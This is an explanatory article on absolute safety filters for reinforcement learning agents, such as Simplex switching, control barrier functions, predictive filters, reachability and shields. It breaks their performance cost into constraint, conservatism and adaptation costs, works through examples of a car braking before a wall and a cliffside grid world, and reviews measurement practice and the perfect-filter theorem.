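# The performance cost of absolute safety filters on learning agents

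## What is an absolute safety filter?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers, passing safe actions through and changing unsafe ones. An absolute, or zero-tolerance, filter is designed to prevent every violation of a safety rule, whereas other methods are meant to keep violations rare or minor on average. Engineers have built safety filters for cars, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and manipulator arms. Several research communities came to the idea separately and gave it different names. Aerospace engineers call it runtime assurance (RTA), computer scientists who work with formal logic call it a shield, and control theorists mostly call it a safety filter.

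Machine learning has made safety filters more attractive. A neural network can control a machine well, but nobody can check in advance what it will do in every situation. Engineers can verify a filter instead of the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the filter gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes.

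A safety filter may lower an agent's performance, because it forbids actions that might have earned high rewards and may also forbid harmless ones. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) dispute what they describe as a common view, that hard safety constraints hinder learning and limit an agent's final performance. They prove that a sufficiently permissive filter need not lower final performance.

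### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment (for a car, perhaps its position and speed) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

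A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

The agent has to try actions with unknown results to find out which ones earn high reward. This is called exploration, and it is the main reason ordinary reinforcement learning is hard to run on real machinery. Without outside knowledge, an agent has to collide with things to learn that collisions reduce its reward.

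On-policy learning algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learn from actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy algorithms, such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), can also learn from actions from other sources, including older versions of the policy. With a filter, the agent's experience includes actions that its policy did not choose, so Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) expected filters to affect the two kinds of algorithm differently. They tested both in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

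### The failure set and the safe set

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as collisions. Some states outside the failure set are also unsafe, because they lead into it whatever the agent does. A safe set contains no failure states, and from each of its states some sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set forever. Control theorists call a set with this second property controlled-invariant.

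A car driving straight at a wall shows the difference. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed towards the wall and b its braking power, meaning the strongest deceleration it can produce. Full braking takes v/b seconds to stop the car and uses up v²/(2b) metres. So the car is safe only if

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the wall at that speed, it has hit nothing yet, but even with full braking it would reach the wall at about 8.4 m/s. A filter that waited until the car was close to the wall would therefore act too late. The stopping distance also grows with speed, reaching 40 metres at 20 m/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car and a cliff, where the braking has to start long before any sensor could detect a fall.

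The inequality describes the largest possible safe set for this car. A smaller one is the set of all states where the car is stationary, and a filter that enforced it would prevent every collision by never letting the car move. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, observe that finding a safe set is usually easy, while finding one large enough to be useful is not. They call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest safe set.

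Uncertainty shrinks the set of states that a designer can treat as safe. If the car's maximum deceleration varies between 4 and 5 m/s² with the road surface, a designer who will accept no collisions must assume 4. The filter then requires 12.5 metres of stopping distance at 10 m/s. On a dry road the car could stop in 10 metres, so the filter keeps it 2.5 metres farther back than necessary.

### How a filter decides

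Hsu and colleagues divide every filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback controller that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. The safety guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe, and the filter allows an action only if that will still be true afterwards. The fallback therefore remains available however badly the agent behaves, though the filter may never have to use it. The main families of filter differ in how they check actions and in what they do when an action fails the check.

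**Switching to a fallback (Simplex).** The Simplex architecture has two controllers and a switch. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second, the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and the agent proposes to hold that speed.

1. The filter predicts the state one step ahead: the car will be 1 metre closer, still at 10 m/s.
2. It checks whether that state lies in the safe set, which here means at least 10 metres from the wall.
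3. If so, the action goes through. If not, the fallback controller brakes at full power.

The filter allows the action at 11 metres from the wall but rejects it at 10.5 metres, and the car brakes instead. One step later, the car is 9.525 metres from the wall and moving at 9.5 m/s. It needs 9.025 metres to stop from that speed, so it is still in the safe set.

This version needs a formula for the safe set, which nobody has for complicated machines. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that simulates the fallback instead. From the predicted next state, the filter simulates the car braking continuously, and it accepts the agent's action if the simulated car stops before the wall. The designer then needs only a small set of obviously safe states, such as standing still, and a manoeuvre that leads there. The designer also chooses when the filter gives control back to the agent. An unlatched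 filter does so as soon as the agent's action passes the check again, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as the end of the manoeuvre.

Switching is simple, but if the agent keeps pushing towards the boundary, control can flip back and forth between the agent and the fallback. Engineers call this chatter. It wears out actuators and is uncomfortable for passengers.

**Control barrier functions.** A barrier filter intervenes gradually. It uses a function h that is zero on the boundary of the safe set and positive inside. For the car, h = 2bd − v² will do. The filter requires that h never fall too fast:

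ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, where κ is a constant that the designer picks. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's proposal:

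minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where x is the state, u the action and f(x, u) the rate at which the state changes. When f depends linearly on u, as in many mechanical systems, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time.

For the car everything reduces to one line. If a is the acceleration towards the wall, then ḣ = −2v(a + b), and the inequality becomes

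a ≤ κ(2bd − v²)/(2v) − b.

The filter applies the acceleration the agent proposes or this bound, whichever is lower. The table shows the outcome for a car travelling at 10 m/s when its agent proposes to hold that speed. The car's actual maximum deceleration is 5 m/s², and κ is 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Switching filter, designed for 5 m/s² | Switching filter, designed for 4 m/s² | Barrier filter, designed for 5 m/s² |
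|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | holds speed | holds speed | holds speed |
| 20 m | holds speed | holds speed | holds speed |
| 15 m | holds speed | holds speed | brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | holds speed | brakes fully | brakes at 4 m/s² |
| 10 m | brakes fully | brakes fully | brakes fully |

At 15 metres, holding speed for another tenth of a second is harmless, so a perfect filter would not intervene, but the barrier filter is already braking at half power. With κ = 2, it would not intervene at that distance but would brake harder later. In choosing κ, the designer trades smooth braking against the agent's freedom to act. Hobbs and colleagues saw this loss of freedom when they tested four filters on the same system, with b = 1 and a controller that always demanded full acceleration. The two switching filters behaved almost identically, and the two barrier filters were slightly more conservative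 because of the α term.

Finding h is the hard part. Distance to the wall does not work, because its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot alter instantly, so the inequality would put no condition on the action. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, report that there is still no universal method for finding h. Different valid choices of h give different safe sets, which are often smaller than the largest one.

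Sources also disagree about whether barrier filters are smoother in practice. Wang and colleagues and Hobbs and colleagues both describe their corrections as gentle, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter and the computation required for online optimisation among their drawbacks, and favours Simplex when computing power and time are limited.

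**Predictive filters.** A predictive filter searches for a safe continuation at every step. In the form that Hsu and colleagues describe, it looks for a sequence of actions û₀, û₁, … over the next H steps that solves

minimise ‖û₀ − u_agent‖²

subject to two conditions: no predicted state lies in the failure set, and the last one lies in a known safe set. The filter applies û₀, discards the rest and searches again at the next step. If a search fails, the remainder of the last successful plan can serve as the fallback. To allow for disturbances, designers enlarge the failure set and shrink the final safe set by as much as the real system might stray from the plan.

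For the car, the plan has to start with an action as close as possible to the one the agent proposes and end with the car at rest before the wall. If the plan covers 1.5 seconds, braking at 5 m/s² can remove only 7.5 m/s, so the filter finds no acceptable plan at any higher speed, even with the wall a kilometre away. A longer horizon removes this restriction but requires more computation. Because the filter searches for a plan, it doesn't need a formula for the safe set, and Wang and colleagues class such methods as implicit safety certificates.

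**Reachability-based filters** try to compute the largest safe set itself. They use a value function V(x), which gives the smallest margin from failure that the system will ever have if it starts in state x and acts as well as possible. The largest safe set consists of the states with V ≥ 0. For the car moving towards the wall, V = d − v²/(2b), which is how far from the wall the car would stop under full braking. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, that is 5 metres.

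Few systems allow such a formula, so engineers compute V by repeated application of an equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

Here g(x) is the current margin from failure, f now gives the next state, and w is a disturbance such as wind or a slippery road. The inner minimum selects the worst disturbance within the assumed limits. If braking deceleration may be anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the filter assumes 4, which gives the same 12.5 metres as before. The filter passes the agent's action if V stays at or above zero in the worst next state. Otherwise it applies the action that maximises the worst-case V.

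If the calculation is exact, the result is the perfect filter for the assumed disturbances. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A simplified car on a race track already needs five: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. For larger systems, designers settle for a smaller safe set or train a neural network to approximate V. They can also combine the two families of filter by using V as the h of a barrier filter where V is smooth enough.

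**Shields.** A shield works on a finite set of states. Alshiekh and colleagues start with a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. They combine it with a coarse model of the environment to define a game against the environment, which wins if the rule is broken. An algorithm solves the game by removing the failure states, then repeatedly removing any state in which every available action might lead to a removed state, until no more qualify. The agent may take any action that is sure to keep it within the remaining states. A shield can enforce this by giving the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or by correcting its choice afterwards.

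Because one entry in the list may stand for many real situations, the model has to cover the worst of them. For example, one grid cell might cover distances from 10 to 11 metres and speeds from 10 to 11 m/s. A car in that cell could be moving at 11 m/s and need 12.1 metres to stop with only 10 available, so the shield must exclude the whole cell. This also excludes a car at 10.5 metres and 10.1 m/s, which needs only 10.2 metres to stop. A finer grid would allow that state but make the game larger.

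### Zero tolerance and expected cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning does not demand absolute safety. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each violation incurs a cost and the agent solves

maximise expected return subject to expected total cost ≤ budget.

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the budget is 0.01. A policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. Oh and colleagues replace the budget with the condition that the system stays out of the failure set at all times with probability 1, which they note is the limiting case of a zero budget.

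The difference also shows during training. A common way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward and raises the penalty while costs exceed the budget. The agent learns which actions are dangerous by taking them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) classes such methods as soft constraints and notes that they can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and usually converge to a safer policy but without any formal guarantee. Their great advantage is that they need no model of the system, whereas absolute filters cannot be used without one.

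Some methods fall between the two and limit the probability of a violation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. The method estimates a range for each probability from sampled data, assumes the worst case within it, and keeps the chance of violating the rule below a chosen threshold, so the shield is not an absolute filter. The guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

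An absolute safety filter's guarantee holds only within an operational design domain, a stated range of conditions such as weather, terrain and the behaviour of others nearby. Hsu and colleagues make this point in reply to the frequent objection that absolute safety is impossible. The objection is right in the sense that a filter can fail outside those conditions. If the designer assumed braking power of 5 m/s² and rain reduces it to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s will hit it at about 4.5 m/s. Some of the conditions concern the filter's own equipment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, stresses fresh state estimates and enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching. A delay of 0.2 seconds at 10 m/s adds 2 metres to the distance the car needs to stop.

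This reply seems right, but it means that a broader guarantee needs more pessimistic assumptions. Verification also makes the filter more cautious. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish safe actions from the smaller set that a filter can verify as safe. An absolute filter can reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one, so it has to block any action it cannot verify in the time available.

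## How is the performance cost of a filter measured?

A filter's performance cost is a difference between two returns, so it depends on which returns a study compares. An agent can lose return because the filter blocks unsafe actions, because it blocks harmless ones, or because the agent has not learned to work with the filter. A study needs four returns to measure these three losses separately.

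### An accounting of four returns

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from a fixed set of starting states, and let F(π) be the behaviour that results when π acts through the filter F. The values in the table are invented.

| Name | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | highest J(π) of any policy | 100 |
| Safe optimum | highest J(π) of any policy that never leaves the largest safe set | 94 |
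| Filtered optimum | highest J(F(π)) of any policy | 88 |
| Achieved return | J(F(π)) for the policy the agent has learned | 81 |

The gaps between neighbouring rows are the three costs:

constraint cost = 100 − 94 = 6

conservatism cost = 94 − 88 = 6

adaptation cost = 88 − 81 = 7

Suppose the car from the previous section gets more reward the sooner it reaches a line one metre before the wall. The fastest policy crosses the line at full speed and crashes. The time lost by braking to stop before the wall is the constraint cost. If the filter assumes weaker brakes than the car has, it brakes too early, and the extra time lost is the conservatism cost. If the agent repeatedly accelerates until the filter intervenes, the car lurches towards the line, which adds an adaptation cost. Better training can remove only the adaptation cost. A less cautious filter can remove the conservatism cost, though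 the agent may then need retraining.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, report figures that come close to this accounting. Their simplest test system is a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within 1 unit of the origin but earns most at a distance of 2. The system is small enough that they could derive the best safe controller mathematically, and it earned −219.37. An agent that learned through an exact filter earned −219.40, so its conservatism and adaptation costs together came to 0.03. An agent that learned through a cruder filter, which ignored the acceleration limit, earned −241.39. If that agent also came close to the best its filter allowed, nearly all of the 22-point loss was conservatism cost.

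They also trained filters from data. Agents that learned their task with such a filter in place earned −220.64, while agents given the filter only after training earned −230.45. Most of that gap is probably adaptation cost, but some may come from the filter itself, which was trained on a different mix of actions in each case.

A looser version of the crude filter scored −187.46, far above the safe optimum, but none of its runs stayed within the limit. A negative conservatism cost therefore suggests that a filter is letting unsafe actions through, and the accounting is meaningful only for filters that block them.

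### Which returns can researchers observe?

Only the achieved return can be measured directly, by running the agent many times. The other three are maxima over all possible policies, and training an agent gives only a lower bound on each. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, therefore treats the return of its unconstrained PPO agent as a rough guide to what an agent can achieve when safety is ignored.

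Researchers can estimate the filtered optimum by training several agents through the filter and taking the best score. If the best agent scores 85 when the true optimum is 88, the conservatism cost will appear to be 9 instead of 6 and the adaptation cost 4 instead of 7, because the 3 points lost to poor training are counted as the filter's overcaution.

The safe optimum is the hardest to find, since it requires the largest safe set and the best policy inside it. Oh and colleagues use it as the benchmark in their proof but say that no practical algorithm can achieve it. Zhang and colleagues did not know the true safe set for their humanoid robot, which has 29 joints. They report that their filtered agent kept 97% of the unfiltered agent's return in a walking task. The missing 3% is an estimate of all three costs combined, and nobody can say how much of it a better filter would recover.

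A simpler comparison runs one policy twice, with the filter and without. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a lower bound of this kind:

J(F(π)) ≥ J(π) − √2 · γε√δ / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits how far the filter may shift the policy's action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ε is the most that a single action can gain or lose relative to the policy's average. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400, although rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 100. The comparison also takes the policy as given, so a policy that never moves the car would show no performance loss under any filter.

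### Other measures

Return is slow to estimate and hard to compare between tasks, so most studies add other measures. The most common is the intervention rate. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the fraction of time steps at which the applied action differs from the proposed one by more than a small threshold. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), where an expert takes the place of the filter, counts whether a run contains any intervention. The two measures can differ widely. If a filter changes 1% of steps in runs of 200 steps, it makes two changes per run on average. The share of runs with an intervention is 100% if every run has two changes, but only 1% if all the changes fall in one run out of a hundred.

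A low intervention rate can hide an overly cautious policy. A car parked 100 metres from the wall never triggers its filter, but it also makes no progress. In one set of experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), agents penalised for interventions averaged 1.04 interventions and a return of −32.9, while another method averaged 6.06 interventions and a return of −7.6. The penalised agents' returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 58, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, fewer interventions did not mean better performance. A high intervention rate doesn't have to mean poor performance either. If an agent holds full throttle and leaves all the braking to a perfect filter, the car may still drive as well as any safe car could.

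The intervention rate also gives little information about a filter's quality. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested learned filters on a simulated aircraft pursued by another. An existing type of filter intervened at 5.4% of steps, and 4.6% of runs ended in a collision. Their own filter intervened at 5.5% of steps and allowed no collisions. A more direct measure of caution is the share of safe states that a filter treats as unsafe, which was 0.59% for the existing filter and 0.71% for theirs. Calculating this share requires knowing the true safe set, which they could compute for the aircraft but not for their systems with nine and thirteen state variables. The measure also weights all states equally, although the loss of return depends on whether the agent had any reason to enter the blocked ones.

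Correction size is the distance between the proposed and the applied action. Researchers report its average or its sum over a run. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) proposes reporting its maximum, because large single corrections usually mean jerky movement. Making the smallest correction at each step does not always give the smallest total. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) compared filters on a simulated drone that had to fly past two obstacles. The squared corrections summed to an average of 200.5 per flight with a standard barrier filter, 101.3 with a filter that also used a neural network's estimate of future corrections, and 83.8 with one that planned 15 steps ahead. The network-based filter sometimes corrected early actions that the standard filter would have passed, which avoided larger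 corrections later. All the filters brought the drone safely to its goal in all 100 test flights, so smaller corrections did not improve the success rate. A large correction may also improve the return if the agent's proposal was bad.

Measuring intervention rate and correction size requires logging both proposed and applied actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats disagreement between proposed and applied actions as a failure signal that is often more important than the reward.

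Computing time per step matters when the filter has to finish before the next action is due. In the drone experiment, the standard filter took 0.31 milliseconds on average, the network-based filter 3.31 and the planning filter 24.97. All three were fast enough because the drone acted only every 150 milliseconds. On a machine that acts every 20 milliseconds, the planning filter would be late on average. The slowest steps matter most, and an average can hide them. The network-based filter's slowest step took 38 milliseconds, which would also be too late on that machine.

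The usual measure of learning speed is the number of samples, or environment steps, an agent needs to reach a target return. The result depends on the target. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained agents to fly a simulated quadrotor. Filtering actions and starting from safe states cut the samples needed to reach a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5, and the samples needed to reach 80% of an agent's own final return by a factor of ten. The second measure makes an agent look efficient if it quickly levels off at a poor return. Counting samples also ignores computing time. With all the paper's changes to training, each step took about five times as long, so if the saving in samples was the same, reaching 200 took about twice as long overall. In a slower, more realistic simulator, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

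To measure jerkiness, *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* takes the change in the action from each step to the next, divides it by the length of the step, and combines the results over the run. In its simplest form this is

√( Σ ‖(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)/Δt‖² ).

If the car switches once from coasting to braking at 5 m/s², with steps of 0.1 seconds, the result is 50. Ten switches back and forth give 158. The measure does not separate the filter's chatter from the agent's own abrupt control, so the result must be compared with a run without the filter. The parked car also scores well on this measure, because its acceleration never changes.

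Finally, researchers can remove the filter and measure the return again. Hamilton and colleagues tested every agent with and without the filter and treated a large fall in return and success as a sign of dependence on it, which some of their 880 agents showed. Such a fall may not matter if the filter will always stay on, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume. The return can also rise without the filter because the agent can break the rules, so researchers need to report violations or task success as well. In Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft tasks, the return includes deductions for speeding and for interventions as well as docking performance, so they report the share of successful dockings separately.

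### The choice of baseline

Most studies report a single difference, between the filtered agent and an agent that learned without a filter. The choice of unfiltered agent can make the same filter look like a cost or a gain. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, a filtered agent that balanced a pole on a cart scored 88.6. An agent with no constraint scored 88.5, so by that comparison the filter had almost no cost. An agent that was penalized for violations scored 54.4, which makes the filter look like an improvement of about 34 points. Both unfiltered agents broke the safety rule on more than a fifth of steps, while the filtered agent never broke it.

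An unconstrained agent is the right baseline for measuring the full performance cost of safety, provided it has trained well. Comparison with a penalised agent tests whether a filter is a better route to safety than a penalty, and the result depends on the penalty's size. Zhang and colleagues note that a small penalty can permit violations, while a large one can make the policy too cautious. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two penalised baselines, one losing 1 point and the other 1,000 points for each step outside the safe region. Testing two penalties is more informative than testing a single value that might happen to favour the filter.

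The third option is to end the episode when the agent breaks a rule. This acts as a hidden penalty, because the agent loses all the reward it would have earned later. At 1 point per step with γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 100 points. Oh and colleagues trained their unfiltered SAC baseline this way, and their filtered agents matched or exceeded it. This is good evidence that filtering compares well with a common alternative, but it does not provide an estimate of the constraint cost, because the baseline was also trained with a strong incentive to stay safe.

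If rewards are mostly negative, the effect reverses and the agent may learn to crash early. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 points to every step of their pendulum task to prevent this. They ended episodes on violation because an agent that continues after a crash must also learn how to recover. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue after violations because they found that early endings kept their unfiltered agents from converging. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on camera images, a violation under the strictest rules can end the episode, forfeit its rewards and add a large cost. Two methods that took costs into account became so cautious that they earned almost nothing, so almost any filter would look good in comparison.

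### Unfair comparisons

Even with a sensible baseline, the two agents may not have faced the same problem. When Hamilton and colleagues reran published studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code, they found three practices that favoured the new methods:

- **Different starting states.** Only the safe agents began from a restricted range of states, so the baseline had to learn the task from a wider one.
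- **Unrecoverable states.** The baseline had to go on learning after events such as a crash, from which no real machine could recover.
- **Unequal tuning.** Researchers adjusted the learning settings for their own method and left the baseline at its defaults.

Once they corrected for these practices, almost all of the improvements credited to the safe methods disappeared. They do not list the studies concerned, so the extent of the problem is hard to judge. But each practice lowers the baseline's return, which makes the performance lost to safety look smaller than it is.

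A filter cannot guarantee the safety of a car that starts 3 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, so a fair comparison starts both agents from safe states. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested all their agents from the same 100 safe starting points, but only some agents had safe starts in training. In their comparison of standard training with the full package of changes, some of the filter's apparent benefit therefore comes from easier starts, although they also report each change separately.

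*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* gives all methods the same distribution of starting states and, wherever possible, the same learning settings. This removes most of the unfairness in the comparison, but shared settings can still favour the method they were first chosen for. Equal tuning would require an equally thorough search for good settings for each method.

Hamilton and colleagues also object to results from a single random seed, the number that fixes an agent's initial network and its random choices during training. Two runs of the same reinforcement learning method can end very differently by chance, and a researcher who runs several can publish only the best. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten runs will typically beat the average by nearly 8 points, which is more than the adaptation cost in the invented example. Hamilton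 and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends at least five seeds, and they used ten.

Three seeds are too few, as the pole-balancing result shows. The penalised agent's return of 54.4 had a standard deviation of 38.1 over three seeds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54 ± 95. This interval is too wide to show that the penalised agent did worse than the filtered one. Ten seeds with the same spread would reduce it to 54 ± 27, which is narrow enough to distinguish the two agents.

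## Must a safety filter cost performance in principle?

A filter that blocks only unsafe actions can leave an agent's eventual performance as high as safety allows. Oh and colleagues proved this in 2025 for agents that learn with the filter in place. Such a filter has no conservatism cost, and the adaptation cost falls to zero if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy the filter allows. The constraint cost remains, because the theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy rather than the best policy overall.

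### The perfect-filter theorem

The theorem relates two versions of a Markov decision process, the formal model behind reinforcement learning. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a).

The safety-critical version adds a failure set F. The agent must solve

maximise expected return subject to Pr[sₜ ∉ F for all t] = 1.

Let Ω* be the largest safe set. An action is safe in state s if every next state it can produce, however improbable, lies in Ω*, and A_safe(s) is the set of these actions. Oh and colleagues show that a policy meets the condition from every starting state in Ω* exactly when it always chooses from A_safe(s). The best return such a policy can achieve is the safe optimum of the previous section.

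The filtered version treats the filter as part of the environment. A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into φ(s, a) and has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The environment responds as if the agent had chosen φ(s, a), and the agent receives r(s, φ(s, a)). No proposal can lead to failure in this version, so it has no remaining constraint, and an ordinary learning algorithm can run on it unchanged.

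The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in Ω*, and that rewards are bounded. The transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter must also stay the same over time. It then makes three claims:

1. The system never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
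3. A policy that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process also comes within ε of the safe optimum, provided that it runs through the same filter.

Safety during training follows from the induction described earlier for all filters. Convergence carries over because the filtered process is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. The claim about performance takes a little more work. In an unconstrained process, the best achievable return from each state satisfies the Bellman equation

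V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state. In the safety-critical process, the maximum runs over A_safe(s) only. In the filtered process it runs over all actions, but φ(s, a) takes the place of a on the right-hand side. As a runs through every possible proposal, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions: the filter never outputs anything else, and it outputs each safe action when the agent proposes it. Both maxima therefore cover the same options, and the two equations are identical. With γ below 1 the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal.

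Informally, the filter leaves every safe policy and its return unchanged, and every filtered policy behaves like some safe policy. The argument doesn't depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Emergency braking allows the same final performance as the gentlest correction, because a fully trained agent can avoid triggering either.

Oh and colleagues say that the agent can be unaware of the filter. This is true in that nobody has to tell the agent which proposals the filter changed, but the agent must train with the filter on, and the filter must stay on afterwards. As Alshiekh and colleagues noted in 2017, an agent that receives the normal reward after a correction may keep proposing unsafe actions, since the filter always replaces them with safe ones.

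### A route beside a cliff

In a small grid world, a robot has to reach a goal four cells to its right. The direct route runs along a ledge three cells long, with a cliff on one side and a wall on the other. The robot can also go around the wall by moving up two cells, right four and down two. It receives a reward of 10 when it is at the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a route of n moves is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

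| Route | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Along the ledge | 4 | 6.56 |
| Around the wall | 8 | 4.30 |

If every move goes exactly where the robot intends, the robot can walk along the ledge safely. A perfect filter blocks only the step over the edge, and the robot can still earn 6.56. No route is shorter than the one along the ledge, so even the constraint cost is zero.

A filter with a safety margin of one cell blocks every cell that borders the cliff. This closes the ledge, and the best remaining route is worth 4.30, a loss of 34%. The entire loss is conservatism cost, so more training cannot recover it.

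Suppose the ledge is icy, so that each of the three moves that start on it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a fall, with no reward. The ledge is still worth 6.54 on average, far more than the detour. But no action on it is certain to be safe, so it falls outside the largest safe set and a perfect filter blocks it. The safe optimum drops to 4.30. The theorem still holds, since the filtered robot does as well as any robot that never risks a fall, but zero tolerance lowers the average reward by 2.24 points. Only a weaker safety rule can avoid this loss, whereas a better filter would have avoided almost the same loss on the dry ledge.

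A rule that allowed failure in 0.3% of runs would still let the agent use the icy ledge. Results similar to the perfect-filter theorem exist for such rules. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a shield that keeps the failure probability below a chosen limit, with a proof that the best policy under the shield achieves close to the best return possible within that limit.

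With a positive limit, however, there is generally no single most permissive shield, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) explains. Suppose the robot's route crosses two icy ledges in a row, and it can take a detour around either one. A limit of 0.3% allows one crossing but not both, so a shield could permit either crossing, and neither choice is more permissive than the other. This conflict cannot arise under zero tolerance, because the union of two safe sets is also safe, so combining all safe sets gives the largest one.

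### How large is the remaining constraint cost?

The performance lost to a safety rule depends on how far the rule conflicts with the reward. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of simulated robot tasks, to compare PPO agents that ignored safety with agents from eight methods that limit expected cost, a measure of safety violations. In six of the tasks, the robots earned more reward by moving faster but had to respect a speed limit. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Even the best agent within the cost limit for each robot, chosen from all eight methods, earned about 35% less reward on average.

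That figure is only a rough estimate of the performance lost to the constraint, since better safe policies may exist. But a robot rewarded for speed has to lose some reward by obeying a speed limit, even under the most permissive filter that enforces the limit.

In other tasks, safety does not reduce performance. In *CRAX*, a PPO agent that ignored safety still stayed within the cost limit in two of eight environments at the first of three levels, but in none at the third.

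### The limit of learning

The theorem also does not determine the adaptation cost for any finite amount of training, because it describes what an agent achieves once its algorithm has converged and gives no rate of convergence. Oh and colleagues mention Q-learning with a table of values as one method that their result covers, but the proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to keep trying every relevant action, including in the filtered environment. Deep neural networks, which most current agents use, generally have no guarantee of reaching the best policy with or without a filter.

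In an early experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot in a grid of 15 by 9 cells to visit two regions in order while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. They built the shield from an exact model of this world, so the best safe path was open to every shielded agent. The only agent to find it submitted a ranking of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one, and received no penalty for corrections. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths. Since the shield blocked no safe actions, their shortfall was adaptation cost.

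### Filters that know only part of the safe set

Most filters enforce a safe set Ω that is smaller than Ω*. The proof still works if Ω replaces Ω* throughout, so an agent that learns through the filter can reach the best return of any policy that stays in Ω.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) had already proved a result of this kind. The paper's system uses a checker to label every action safe or unsafe, and replaces each unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. The proof shows that every safe policy behaves identically with and without this replacement, and that every policy in the filtered environment has a safe equivalent in the original. The agent therefore loses reward only where safety requires it. "Safety" here means whatever the checker accepts, so if the checker in the cliff world included a one-cell margin,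 the proof would hold and the robot would still lose 34%.

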